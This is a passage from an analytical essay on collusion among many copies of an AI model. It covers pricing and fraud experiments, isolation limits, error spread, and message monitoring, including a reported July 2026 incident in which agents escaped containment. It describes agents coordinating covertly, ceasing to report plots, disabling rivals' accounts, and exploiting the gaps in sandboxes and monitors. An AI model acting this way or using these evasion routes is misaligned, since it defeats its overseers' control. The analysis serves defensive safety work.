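Keppo and colleagues tested whether AI agents follow the same pattern. Each agent ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion weights and set a price in every round. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, with a discount factor (δ) of 0.95. Agents could see one another's past prices but could not exchange messages. The researchers ran ten games of up to 1,000 rounds for each group size. They treated prices as settled after 100 rounds in a row within 5% of one another.

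| Agents | Average rounds until prices settled | Average price | Above the competitive price for two sellers | Above the competitive price for that many sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | Never | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Three agents took slightly longer than two to settle on prices but charged more. Four took much longer and charged less than groups of two or three. With five, prices did not settle in any of the ten games, and the agents repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that they worried about rivals undercutting them.

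Keppo and colleagues compare every group with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. This understates collusion in the larger groups, because the competitive price normally falls as sellers are added. The last column instead uses a competitive price for each group size, calculated from the study's demand formula. For five sellers, that price is about $1.31. The five agents charged 15% more, even though their prices never settled.

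Impatience probably didn't stop the five agents from colluding. In the simple cartel model, firms with a discount factor (δ) of 0.95 can sustain collusion in groups of up to 20. The agents seem to have struggled to agree on a price because they could only observe one another's past prices. Messages might remove that difficulty, so five may be a poor guide to how many agents could collude if they could talk freely.

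It may also be a poor guide to stronger models. Pairs of GPT-5-mini agents charged 57% more than the competitive price, compared with 22% more for the DeepSeek pairs. But a simple instruction to avoid collusion was enough to bring the GPT-5-mini price down to 29% below the competitive level.

### How copies differ from firms

Each firm in a cartel would prefer to have the whole market, but copies of a model may share a goal. If they do, a copy gains nothing by betraying the group, so D is no larger than C and the minimum δ in the general condition is zero or less. Collusion then lasts no matter how many copies there are or how little they value the future.

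Copies don't necessarily share a goal, because a developer may reward each one separately for its own task. Such copies can still help one another if helping takes little effort, as when one posts a password that others can use. But they could also have a reason to defect, for example if the developer rewarded them for reporting a plot.

Copies may also reason alike. A copy that knows it is dealing with copies of itself might conclude that the others will make whatever choice it makes, which a firm can't assume about its rivals. Cooperation would then look safe to the copy, because it would not expect to cooperate alone.

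Experiments with Avalon-M1-Mini, the model trained for teamwork, suggest that copies with the same weights do not always make the same choice. Zarov and colleagues had groups of eight copies play a stag hunt, a game in which each player can take a small guaranteed reward or try for a larger one that requires at least six players to try for it. Early in training, 98% of agents went for the larger reward. By the end, only 56% did, and many explained that they could not rely on the others. In one game the eight copies split evenly. In the published extracts the agents call the other players "people", so they may not have realised that the others were copies, and a group that did realise this might coordinate better.

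### Would any copy report the others?

A large group has more members who might give a plot away. Suppose 100 copies know of a plot and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If they all make the same decision, the chance is 1%, the same as for a single copy.

The true chance of a report is probably between 1% and 63%. If the copies all make the same decision nine times in ten and decide independently the rest of the time, the chance is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 63%, or about 7%.

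| Copies that know of the plot | Decide independently | Decide alike nine times in ten | Always decide alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.9% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 7.2% | 1% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 10.9% | 1% |

In the middle column, the chance never exceeds 10.9%, however many copies run. A developer that wants to rely on copies reporting one another therefore needs to know how often copies make the same decision, as well as how often a single copy reports when tested alone.

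Zarov and colleagues measured how reporting changed as they trained Avalon-M1-Mini. They saved ten versions of the model during training and ran each version 30 times in three scenarios. In one, a group of eight agents could take control from a human committee. In another, agents playing engineers came under pressure to sign a doctored safety report. In the third, based on the July 2026 incident, other agents urged the model to join a cyberattack.

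| Scenario | Did agents refuse the harmful act? | Reporting at training step 50 | Reporting later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from people | Yes, all 2,400 | In every run | In at most 7% of runs from step 100 |
| Doctored safety report | Yes, at least 99% | By 68% of engineers | Down to 36%, then back to 68% and 53% at the end |
| Cyberattack | Yes, in every run | In 77% of runs | In at most 3% of runs from step 150, and none from step 186 |

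Training didn't make the agents willing to take part, but in two of the three scenarios they almost stopped reporting the problem. They still noticed it. Up to step 180, at least one agent considered alerting the responsible team in 97% or more of the cyberattack runs. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but did not test this.

The takeover result also shows that the 1% in the calculation above is plausible. If eight agents decide independently and at least one reports in 7% of runs, each agent reports about 0.9% of the time. With a hundred such agents, the chance that at least one reports would be about 60% if they still decided independently, and much lower if they tended to make the same decision.

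These tests kept the size of the group fixed, so they don't show whether an agent is less likely to report in a larger group. Psychologists have found that human bystanders may each leave it to someone else to act. If agents did the same, extra copies might not make a report more likely. For example, if each copy's chance of reporting fell from 1% in a group of 100 to 0.1% in a group of 1,000, the chance of at least one report would stay at 63%.

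### When a few accomplices are enough

A plot does not always need every copy to join. Suppose it needs five willing participants, and each copy independently has a 1% chance of being willing. The chance that a group contains at least five willing copies is about 0.3% for 100 copies and 97% for 1,000. The willing copies would still have to find one another, and one that approached an unwilling copy might be reported. But if most copies refuse without reporting, as Avalon-M1-Mini's did, looking for accomplices carries little risk.

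A simulation of online fraud gives some idea of what a small group can do. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) put 110 agents on an imitation social network. A hundred played ordinary users. The other ten, all running on the same model, were instructed to trick as many users as possible into sending them money, and could plan together in private messages.

| Model behind the ten fraudsters | Users who lost money | Private conversations that ended in a payment |
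|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion weights) | 2% | 0% |

DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about equally persuasive in private, but the DeepSeek-R1 group defrauded more than twice as many people. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to the group's public activity, where accomplices brought in more victims by promoting one another's posts. They also found that letting fraudsters coordinate in private made fraud worse, all else being equal.

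Because the fraudsters were following orders, the experiment is weak evidence about whether copies would start a plot on their own. Most models almost never refused the orders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the researchers describe as the most cautious of these, refused 0.3% of the time. The exception was the largest Llama model, which often chose to do nothing. With the other models, an operator who wanted copies to collude would have faced few defectors.

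### Coordination without messages

The pricing agents coordinated just by watching one another's prices. The agents in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) didn't even have a profit motive. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options, assigned at random. The researchers then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it everyone else's current choice and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them to agree.

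Nine of the ten models that they compared closely followed the same formula. Let m be the share of agents that favour the first option minus the share that favour the second. The chance that the next agent chooses the first option is

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly a model follows the crowd. Suppose 60% of agents favour the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 1, the next agent chooses that option about 60% of the time, and the majority has no tendency to grow. If β is 3, the agent chooses it 77% of the time, and the majority soon snowballs.

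Full agreement requires the majority force, β, to be above roughly half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, which is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows. Agents running the same model are therefore very unlikely to reach full agreement beyond a certain group size. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study.

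Larger groups find it harder to agree, as in a cartel, but the size of the largest group that can agree rises steeply with the model's ability. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so group size alone may be little obstacle to a current model. The *Science Advances* study also covers only a very simple kind of agreement. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the study found a basic ingredient of cooperation and did not show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

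The limit may also depend on how agents receive the information. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurements and argues that agents fail to notice a narrow majority in a long list of choices. When 75% of the choices favored one option, agents followed it at every group size. If so, a running tally might let much larger groups agree. However, De Marzo and colleagues had found that results on plain counting tasks differed little between models or between long and short lists, which suggests that misreading the list doesn't fully explain the limit.

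Conformity can make a group of agents go wrong even if no member has a bad aim. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later preprints that suggest conformity can make models accept wrong answers and unsafe values. De Marzo, a co-author of one of them, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), says that individually well-behaved agents can settle into a stable, misaligned state through conformity alone. Testing one copy at a time would not reveal such a state.

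In all these experiments, agents could at least see what others had done. Copies with no channel between them can still act alike, because the same weights tend to produce the same response to the same situation. Suppose two copies each have to guess which of 1,000 folders the other will leave a file in. If they chose at random, they would pick the same one 0.1% of the time. If the model picks one particular folder 40% of the time, they will match at least 16% of the time. Similarly, isolated reviewers with the same flaw could all approve an unsafe system, however many the developer ran.

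### The case that more systems are safer

The engineer Eric Drexler has long argued that using many AI systems can make collusion easier to prevent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed dividing work among specialised systems instead of relying on one general agent. A later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, describes a process in which some systems compete to propose plans and others look for faults in them. People choose a plan, specialised agents carry it out step by step, and separate systems monitor the work. A deceptive proposal would have to get past every critic, because a single honest critic could expose it.

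Drexler argues that collusion is avoidable and that developers can create the conditions that make it fail. He does not claim that every large group is safe. The table compares the conditions he describes with those in a group of copies doing research.

| Condition that makes collusion harder | Would many copies of one research AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| There are many participants | Yes |
| One defector can ruin the plan | Only if the plan needs everyone's help or silence |
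| Participants have different histories and opposing aims | Mostly no, though their instructions can differ |
| Communication is limited | Only if the developer limits it |
| Decisions are one-off and others can't observe them | No, if agents work for days in shared files |
| Participants don't know one another's situation | Partly, since a copy can guess how the others think |

Adding copies helps only with the first condition, so the argument is much stronger for a mixed group of models than for 1,000 copies of one model.

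Critics reply that systems much more intelligent than people would see that they could all do better by cooperating against their operators, and would find a way to do it. Drexler answers that this assumes collusion is robust, when it may be fragile under conditions developers would want anyway. Another critic points out that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle is more likely to find enough allies. Drexler responds that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people, and that developers can deliberately build AI systems that differ from one another. This second reply works if one defector can stop the plot, but not if a few accomplices can succeed while everyone else stays silent.

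In the pricing experiments, some differences between agents limited collusion more than others. When Keppo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-weight model with a 14-billion-weight relative, the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's lead, and prices were still 21% above the competitive level. Prices were only 10% above that level when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and 7% when one couldn't see its rival's prices. When a language model was paired with Q-learning, a simpler method that learns by trial and error, prices never settled. A smaller version of the same model may therefore be a less effective monitor than a system with a different aim or design.

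### Could the other copies stop a rogue one?

The blog post *“Redundant” AI alignment* gives a mathematical version of the case for running many AIs. In its model, a developer runs n AIs, each of which may try to escape control. The others can stop it if their combined strength is greater than its own. If the AIs can't cooperate at all, none can stop the strongest one, so only its behavior matters. Adding AIs then helps only if stronger AIs are less likely to go wrong. If the AIs can cooperate, adding more usually helps.

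The post assumes that M cooperating AIs of equal strength are M^(1−c) times as strong as one, where c reflects how much strength they lose in working together. This is the power law for group output, with λ equal to 1 − c. With a λ of 0.5 to 0.7, 99 copies would be 10 to 25 times as strong as the one rogue copy they were trying to stop. They would probably succeed even if the rogue copy gained a large advantage by choosing when to act.

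The post's estimates assume that each AI has, on average, a 5% chance of going wrong. In the post's model, if the AIs' abilities stay fairly similar, the risk of catastrophe is at most 15% with ten AIs, at 95% confidence, and is very unlikely to exceed 1% with 200. If their abilities drift far apart, a risk above 10% remains quite likely even with 200, because one AI may become too strong for the rest to stop. Copies of one model have nearly equal abilities, so this should be less of a problem for them.

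The bigger problem is that the model treats each failure as a separate event and assumes that rogue AIs don't help one another. The post acknowledges that they might. Suppose k of n equal copies go wrong and cooperate. If both sides follow the same power law and neither has an advantage, the rogue copies win once they are more than half the group. But the post's central assumption is that a rogue AI has an advantage, which reduces the effective strength of those trying to stop it to about 37% of its normal value. The rogue copies would then win with only 12% of the group if λ is 0.5, or 19% if λ is 0.7.

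These percentages are the same for a group of 100 as for a group of 1,000. Extra copies provide protection if failures are rare and independent, because the rogue share then almost always stays small. If a flaw in the shared weights makes a fifth of the copies go wrong in the same situation, running ten times as many copies produces ten times as many rogue ones, and they still make up a fifth of the group.

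## What do isolation and narrow channels change?

If running more copies doesn't reliably make collusion harder, a developer can instead restrict what the copies can tell one another. The table lists eight ways to do this, roughly from strictest to loosest. A developer can combine several.

| Limit | Danger it reduces | Work it slows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full isolation | Joint plans and copied errors | Anything that builds on other copies' results | Copies acting alike, and shared services nobody thought of |
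| Reports to a person only | The same, and a person sees each result before it spreads | Everything, once reports arrive faster than people can read | A person passing on a bad idea |
| Reports to an orchestrator | Workers recruiting one another directly | Work where agents need one another's details | A faulty orchestrator, which reaches every worker |
| Small groups with one representative each | Spread from one group to the rest | Sharing a discovery across groups | Collusion inside a group or among representatives |
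| Fixed message formats | Detailed plans and instructions | Explaining an unexpected result | Short secrets, and small messages that add up |
| Limits on length, rate and recipients | Fast spread | Sharing code and warning everyone at once | Slow spread and very dense messages |
| Delayed delivery | Harm that outpaces staff | Work with many rounds of exchange | Harm that staff don't notice during the delay |
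| Memory erased between tasks | Plans that outlast a task | Long projects | Notes stored elsewhere, and plans within one task |

Isolating the whole group limits what it can affect, but its members can still plan together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealed or partly open sandboxes in which agents deal with one another under market rules, with records that people can check.

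### Isolation has to cover everything the copies share

Copies can still affect each other with their messaging tool turned off if one can change something another reads, such as a file store, code repository, user account, saved note or cache (a store of recently fetched files that speeds up later requests). In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for such links in 14 public set-ups for testing agents, where each run should be separate.

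mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents, gave each run its own container, a software environment with its own files. But the containers joined the same default network, so a test program in one could read data from another. Turning off the network blocked this and still let the agent run code locally. Harbor, another system, gave each project its own network, and a similar attempt to read data failed.

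Some possible links did not involve a network. In WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, separate browsers can share the same accounts and website database. The scoring stage of SWE-bench Pro reused one workspace, so one attempt could overwrite another's files. Wu and colleagues did not test whether agents would find and use these links.

Agents with internet access can communicate through any public page they can edit. Wu and colleagues cite an analysis of one wiki's edit history that found about 18,000 posts from agents calling themselves OpenAI systems, and some of these agents were exchanging answers.

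Copies can share resources that none of them can change. For example, 1,000 copies can read the same fixed set of software packages, and no copy can alter what the others find. But a copy that needs a missing package has to wait for staff to add it.

Preventing agents from messaging each other while they still share a resource can cause new problems. ZenML's *Multiagent AI Systems in Production* (2026), a software company's summary of experiments by Anthropic, describes agents that shared a queue for running jobs but had no way to coordinate. They all wrote programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. The queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

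In another of these experiments, three copies each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. Some disabled rivals' accounts or shut down their programs, though others agreed to a truce. Giving each one its own copy of the program would have removed the cause of the conflict.

Even complete isolation doesn't stop copies from acting alike. In one Anthropic test, 18 of 30 agents tried to create a code repository branch with the same name at the same time.

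### OpenAI's changes after July 2026

When OpenAI rebuilt its package server in early July, it also stopped giving new workloads the shared login. This didn't separate the copies, because the server still accepted changes from anyone, and the agents built their second message board without logging in.

In August, OpenAI announced much stricter separation. High-risk or untrusted code must now run in a virtual machine behind two independent layers of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the wider computer cluster. OpenAI is restricting outside connections to approved destinations, and further controls should stop a compromised service from opening new routes. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach, and using its own models to search for gaps.

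Most of these measures close routes to the internet or to other internal systems. Two copies could still exchange notes through a service that has no outside connection, so the work on supporting services probably matters most for keeping copies apart. High-risk workloads can keep a cached internet service where they need one. This exception needs close checking because agents used an earlier service of this kind to write to Hugging Face in May.

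OpenAI is also building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This could help when a barrier fails, but it addresses only part of what happened in July. Most of the agents that joined the attack were looking for information to help with their own tasks, not following another agent's instructions. An agent that has learned to refuse unauthorised instructions might still use a password it finds on a message board. OpenAI says it is also training models to stay within their permissions in that situation, but it published no test results for either kind of training with the announcement.

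OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it tightened security, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It described the cost and the delays to its research as significant.

### People, orchestrators and representatives

Sending every report to a person keeps the copies apart, but people read slowly. If 1,000 copies report every hour and each report takes two minutes to read, one person would need about 33 hours to read an hour's reports. Five people could keep up if the copies reported once a day.

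A person can also become the link between copies. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated people who each had a private AI assistant. The assistants couldn't message one another, but their users exchanged ordinary files. In the larger simulations with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, malicious instructions planted in one file spread to 60% to 80% of the assistants, through chains of up to eight hand-offs.

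That attack relied on an outside service that the attacker controlled, so strict limits on outside connections would block it. Without the service, the instructions degraded as assistants summarised and paraphrased them. Staff who forward one copy's findings to another copy could spread a mistake in a similar way. Rewriting the findings first would probably reduce the risk, but it takes staff more time.

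An orchestrator reads much faster than a person, and workers that can write only to it can't recruit one another directly. But it often runs on the same weights as the workers, so it may share their flaws. A developer could use a different model as the orchestrator, or restrict the orchestrator to assigning tasks from an approved list. The list would slow research whenever the work took an unexpected turn.

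Small groups are a compromise between isolating every copy and letting all of them communicate. Suppose a developer divides 1,000 copies into 100 groups of ten and lets one representative from each group talk to the other representatives. The number of possible links falls from 499,500 to 9,450, with 4,500 inside the groups and 4,950 between representatives. Copies can then spread an unapproved plan outside their group only through its representative.

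Useful discoveries have to pass through the same channel, and some may get lost. Anthropic tested groups of models in which the facts everyone knew pointed to the wrong decision, and only individual members knew the facts that supported the right one. According to ZenML, more capable models made better use of these private facts, but even the best had room to improve. A representative that reports only what its group agrees on would leave such facts out.

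None of these arrangements restricts what copies learn by watching one another's actions. In an Anthropic pricing game, groups of three to eight agents that could message each other privately agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed direct communication, agents still colluded by matching the prices on a public listing.

### How much a narrow channel can carry

A fixed format restricts the content of a message as well as its route. Engineers measure a channel's capacity in bits, where one bit is a choice between two options. A message chosen from 16 status codes, such as "finished" or "out of memory", can carry up to 4 bits, because 2^4 = 16.

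Many narrow channels can together carry a lot of information. A copy that sends a four-bit report every hour can send 96 bits a day, so 1,000 copies can send 96,000. At eight bits per character, that is enough for 12,000 characters of plain text, or about four pages.

The risk depends on who receives the codes. If they go only to a screen that staff watch, no copy learns anything from them. If an orchestrator reads them all, it can receive 96,000 bits, though each copy sends only the equivalent of 12 characters. Reducing the list to four codes and limiting each copy to one report a day would cut the total to 2,000 bits.

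These figures are upper limits. If 95% of reports meant "working normally" and the other 15 codes were equally common, each report would carry about half a bit on average. But colluding copies could use all 16 codes equally often, so a developer should plan for the maximum.

A narrow channel restricts research more than it restricts some kinds of misuse. At 96 bits a day, one copy would need more than two years to send another a 10,000-character program, but it could send an eight-character password in a day. Status codes are therefore enough for reporting progress but not for sharing methods, and they do little to prevent the leak of a short secret.

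A 200-character free-text message that uses only the 26 letters and spaces can hold up to 951 bits, about 238 times as much as one status code.

### Clearer messages or denser ones?

Ngo and Hobson disagreed about whether narrow channels make a group easier to understand. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo supported the idea by comparing AGIs to people, whose language carries much less information than their thoughts. A developer could keep the channels between AGIs similarly narrow.

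Hobson's reply accepted part of this. If agents have one bit of very important information and gigabytes of slightly useful data, a one-bit channel forces them to send the important bit, which shows an observer what matters. But the compression he expected would also remove the predictable patterns that code-breakers often rely on. In a perfectly compressed message, an outsider could guess the next bit correctly only about half the time.

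Neither offered an experiment, and the answer probably depends on the kind of limit. If the developer writes a short list of codes and defines each one, agents have little room to invent denser wording. They have more room under a length limit on free text, because they choose the wording. Copies of one model may also be unusually good at understanding clipped messages, as the agents on the July message board seemed to be. A developer that wants readable messages should probably allow full sentences and limit how many an agent can send.

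### When an error keeps spreading

An error or an unapproved goal can spread through a group much as an infection does. Suppose an affected agent passes it to d others, and each of them adopts it with probability q. In the simplest version of Wu and colleagues' model, each affected agent then affects

R = d × q

others on average. If R is above 1, the error can keep growing. If R is below 1, it dies out.

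For example, if each affected agent writes to ten others and 20% of them adopt the error, R is 2. One affected agent leads to two more, then four, then eight. After nine rounds the total would be 1,023, although in a group of 1,000 the growth would slow as fewer unaffected agents remained. If the developer limits each agent to four recipients, R falls to 0.8, and the expected total is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5

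The limit doesn't stop new errors from starting. If each of 1,000 copies has a 1% chance of starting an error on a given day, about ten errors will start that day and eventually affect about 50 copies in total.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) measured this kind of spread among six copies of Grok 4.3 in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. They introduced an error into one copy and varied how many others each copy could write to. The middle column comes from 36 tasks, and the last column comes from 12 of those tasks.

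| Links per agent | Agents that adopted the error directly from the first | Share of the other five agents affected in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

On average, a third of the agents that received the error adopted it, regardless of how many links they had. R therefore passed 1 between two and four links. A fifth link didn't raise the final share, probably because such a small group soon runs out of new agents to reach.

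Cutting links also gives agents fewer chances to compare answers. In one of Niu and colleagues' calculations, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time and take a majority vote with the agents they are linked to. Each needs 16 links to be right 90% of the time. The calculation assumes that an affected agent passes an error along each link 0.12 times on average. If a third of recipients adopt the error, 16 to 24 links per agent give 90% accuracy and keep R below 1. If two thirds adopt it, no number of links does both. The calculation also assumes that agents make mistakes independently, so copies of one model would probably need more links to reach 90%.

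The number of recipients matters less if the developer already limits how much each agent can send in total. An agent that writes to more recipients then sends less to each, and R stays the same in Niu and colleagues' model. A message board bypasses this limit because every agent can read a single post. The developer therefore has to limit deliveries as well as messages sent.

The chance of adoption can be much higher than a third. Wu and colleagues tested four model set-ups on 20 scenarios. On normal tasks, agents carried out a prohibited action at most 5% of the time. The rate was 40% to 95% when they inherited another model's unfinished unsafe work with the instruction "Continue". This was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when they received the harmful request directly.

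A limit of two recipients would keep R at 0.8 at a rate of 40%, but would let it reach 1.9 at 95%. These rates probably overstate the effect of a note from a stranger, because the agents received the unsafe work as part of their own history. Each set-up ran each scenario only once per condition, and the test did not measure whether agents passed the work on.

Deliberate attacks can spread much faster. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects a spreading ratio, comparable to R, of 21 to 32 for instructions designed to copy themselves between agents. It assumes that each agent has five active contacts per cycle and that an affected agent has a 5% chance of being cleaned up each cycle. At that clean-up rate, limiting recipients would not be enough to stop the spread, because even one contact per cycle would give a ratio of about 6 to 12 by the same formula. With one contact and a 50% chance of clean-up,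 the ratio would fall to between 0.5 and 0.9.

### Delay and erased memory

Delaying messages doesn't change R, but it makes each round of spread take longer. The error in the first example takes nine hours to go through nine rounds with hourly delivery, or nine days if the developer holds every message for a day. Holding messages for a day would also make a research project with ten rounds of exchange take about ten days longer. The delay helps only if someone uses the time to screen the messages or check on the group.

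Erasing memory can lower R by shortening the time an agent stays affected. Suppose an affected agent contacts one other agent an hour, and 20% of the agents it contacts adopt the error. Over ten hours it affects two others on average, but if the developer erases its memory after four hours, it affects only 0.8. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) reports that malicious effects persist when an attack reaches an agent's memory. Erasing memory mainly hurts long projects, where a copy may repeat failed experiments because it no longer remembers them.

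Notes stored outside an agent's memory can undo much of this protection. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication often began when one agent left a note in an outside system, usually as a memory aid, and others found it. Agents that regularly lose their memory have more reason to leave such notes. A fresh copy can also pick up a bad idea from a file an earlier copy wrote, so the developer has to clear or check stored files whenever it erases memory.

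## What can reading the messages catch?

Copies that work together need some open channels, and a developer can read or automatically screen the messages before or after delivery. Screening a message before delivery can stop it from reaching anyone, but the team has to wait. Reviewing it afterwards avoids this delay, but other copies may already have acted on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* likewise lists blocking and monitoring as separate safeguards.

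### Waiting for the screener

Suppose a screener can check k messages a minute and an average of a messages arrive each minute. In the simplest queueing model, where messages arrive at random and some take much longer to check than others, the average delay in minutes is

1/(k − a)

The table shows the delay for a screener that can check ten messages a minute.

| Messages arriving per minute | Share of capacity in use | Average delay |
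|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 seconds |
| 8 | 80% | 30 seconds |
| 9 | 90% | 1 minute |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 minutes |

Going from five messages a minute to eight adds only 18 seconds of delay, but going from 9 to 9.9 adds nine minutes. At ten or more, the queue keeps growing. The message board of July 2026 averaged nearly ten messages and files a minute over five days and was much busier on some days than others, so this screener would have fallen hours behind. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes group sent about 510 messages a minute. If a person needs a minute to check each one, more than 500 people would have to be reading at once, so screening on that scale has to be automatic.

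How much a delay matters depends on the work. A ten-minute wait is tolerable if each round of messages includes a half-hour training run, but not if the agents normally answer one another within seconds.

A developer can also screen only the riskiest steps in advance and review the rest later. OpenAI's Codex has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks actions that need special permission before they run, and blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. In preliminary tests on transcripts from the July incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

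The incident also suggests how quickly a later review has to happen. On 11 July, agents first extracted private data from Hugging Face at 04:38, and by 05:04 they had posted working login details on the board. A review that took 30 minutes would have been too late to stop them from sharing those details, but it could still have stopped them from running their own commands on the company's servers, which they did not do until 16:07.

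OpenAI was already monitoring its internal coding agents at about this speed. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents* describes a system that rated the severity of each interaction within 30 minutes of its end. The system had reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions in about five months, and OpenAI hoped eventually to check actions before they ran.

### Missed plots and false alarms

Reading a small sample of messages takes little work, but it is likely to miss a plot that involves only a few messages. Suppose a developer reads 1% of messages and recognises half of the bad ones in that sample. Each bad message then has a 0.5% chance of being caught, and the chance of catching at least one of n bad messages is 1 − 0.995^n.

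| Bad messages in the plot | Chance of noticing if the developer reads 1% | Chance of noticing if it reads everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 20 | 9.5% | More than 99.9% |
| 200 | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | More than 99.9% |

The chance of noticing a plot reaches 50% only after 138 bad messages. Even a long plot may succeed before anyone notices it, and leaking a password may take only one message.

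These figures assume that the reader has an independent chance of recognising each message. But a reader that doesn't understand a plot will probably miss every message about it. If there is a 50% chance that the reader understands the plot, the chance of noticing a plot that involves 200 messages from a 1% sample falls from 63% to 43%. Reading every message raises it only to 50%.

Reading everything also produces false alarms. A screener that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would produce about 700 false alarms in a group that sends 70,000. At five minutes each, staff would need about 58 hours to check them. If the group also sent 200 bad messages and the screener recognised half of those, only about one alert in eight would be real. Alignment research could make this worse, since agents that study deception or jailbreaks have to write about them.

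Counting alerts by sender gives staff less to check. Suppose 1,200 agents send 58 harmless messages each, and about 700 of those messages are flagged by chance. If staff look only at agents with three or more flagged messages, they would have about 25 agents to check instead of 700 separate messages. They would almost certainly still check an agent that sent 20 bad messages. The developer should also count alerts across the whole group, in case the bad messages come from many senders.

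Checking each alert several times also cuts false alarms. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automatic layers: probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity; a model that reviews the agent's work; an investigative agent; and a fuller automated investigation. People then respond. If a second check wrongly upheld 5% of the 700 false alarms, only 35 would remain. But every layer can also dismiss real problems. If two checks each recognised 90% of bad messages and made their mistakes independently, both would flag only 81%.

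If the copies are not supposed to communicate at all, this sorting is unnecessary, because any message between them shows that the isolation has failed. OpenAI's new escalation rules treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a possible trigger for a response.

### What OpenAI's monitors would have caught

OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' chains of thought, but it wasn't running them on the tests that led to the July incident. It later evaluated its current monitoring system on the incident and concluded that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If OpenAI dates the breach from the first extraction of data, the alert would also have come before an agent found the login details that made the breach possible.

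This result probably makes the monitors look better than they are. During its investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to make them better at recognising the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, so they might do worse on a plot that looked different. The July agents were also unusually easy to read, since they often wrote openly that they were acting outside their task.

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this kind of monitoring offers little practical protection, because spotting misconduct in one transcript is much easier than reliably alerting staff across millions. OpenAI's result partly addresses this objection, since it concerns when staff would have received an alert. But OpenAI did not give a false-alarm rate, so it's unclear how many other alerts staff would have had to deal with at the same time.

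An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. In June, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to agents using a message board and let the test continue. On 19 July, a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 about unusual requests to an identity system. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained full control of one machine in OpenAI's research cluster.

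OpenAI has since made several changes:

- It requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. For its more capable Astra models, the rule covers all other work with tools as well.
- Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour.
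- If responders can't establish within 30 minutes of a severe page that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- It is building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

The pause rule requires staff to justify letting runs continue. Under such a rule, staff would have had to pause the runs by about 12:35 on 19 July, two hours before agents read the stored secrets, assuming the alert counted as severe and staff knew which runs to pause. At first they did not know that the alert came from ExploitGym, so OpenAI is also developing tools to find and stop runs by type of agent or test.

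Under the two half-hour limits, an hour could still pass between the discovery of a problem and a pause. At the July board's average rate, agents would send nearly 600 more messages in that time. The pause also depends on a working off switch, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports a later incident in which OpenAI's kill switch failed.

A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may also share their blind spots or even collude with them. In the discussion under *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a member of the team agrees that collusion is a concern and says several monitors, including older models, read every run. Using different models should help, because copies of the same model would probably miss many of the same messages.

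Messages and records may not be faithful. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low, Che and colleagues, 2026) finds signs that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

### The cost of reading everything afterwards

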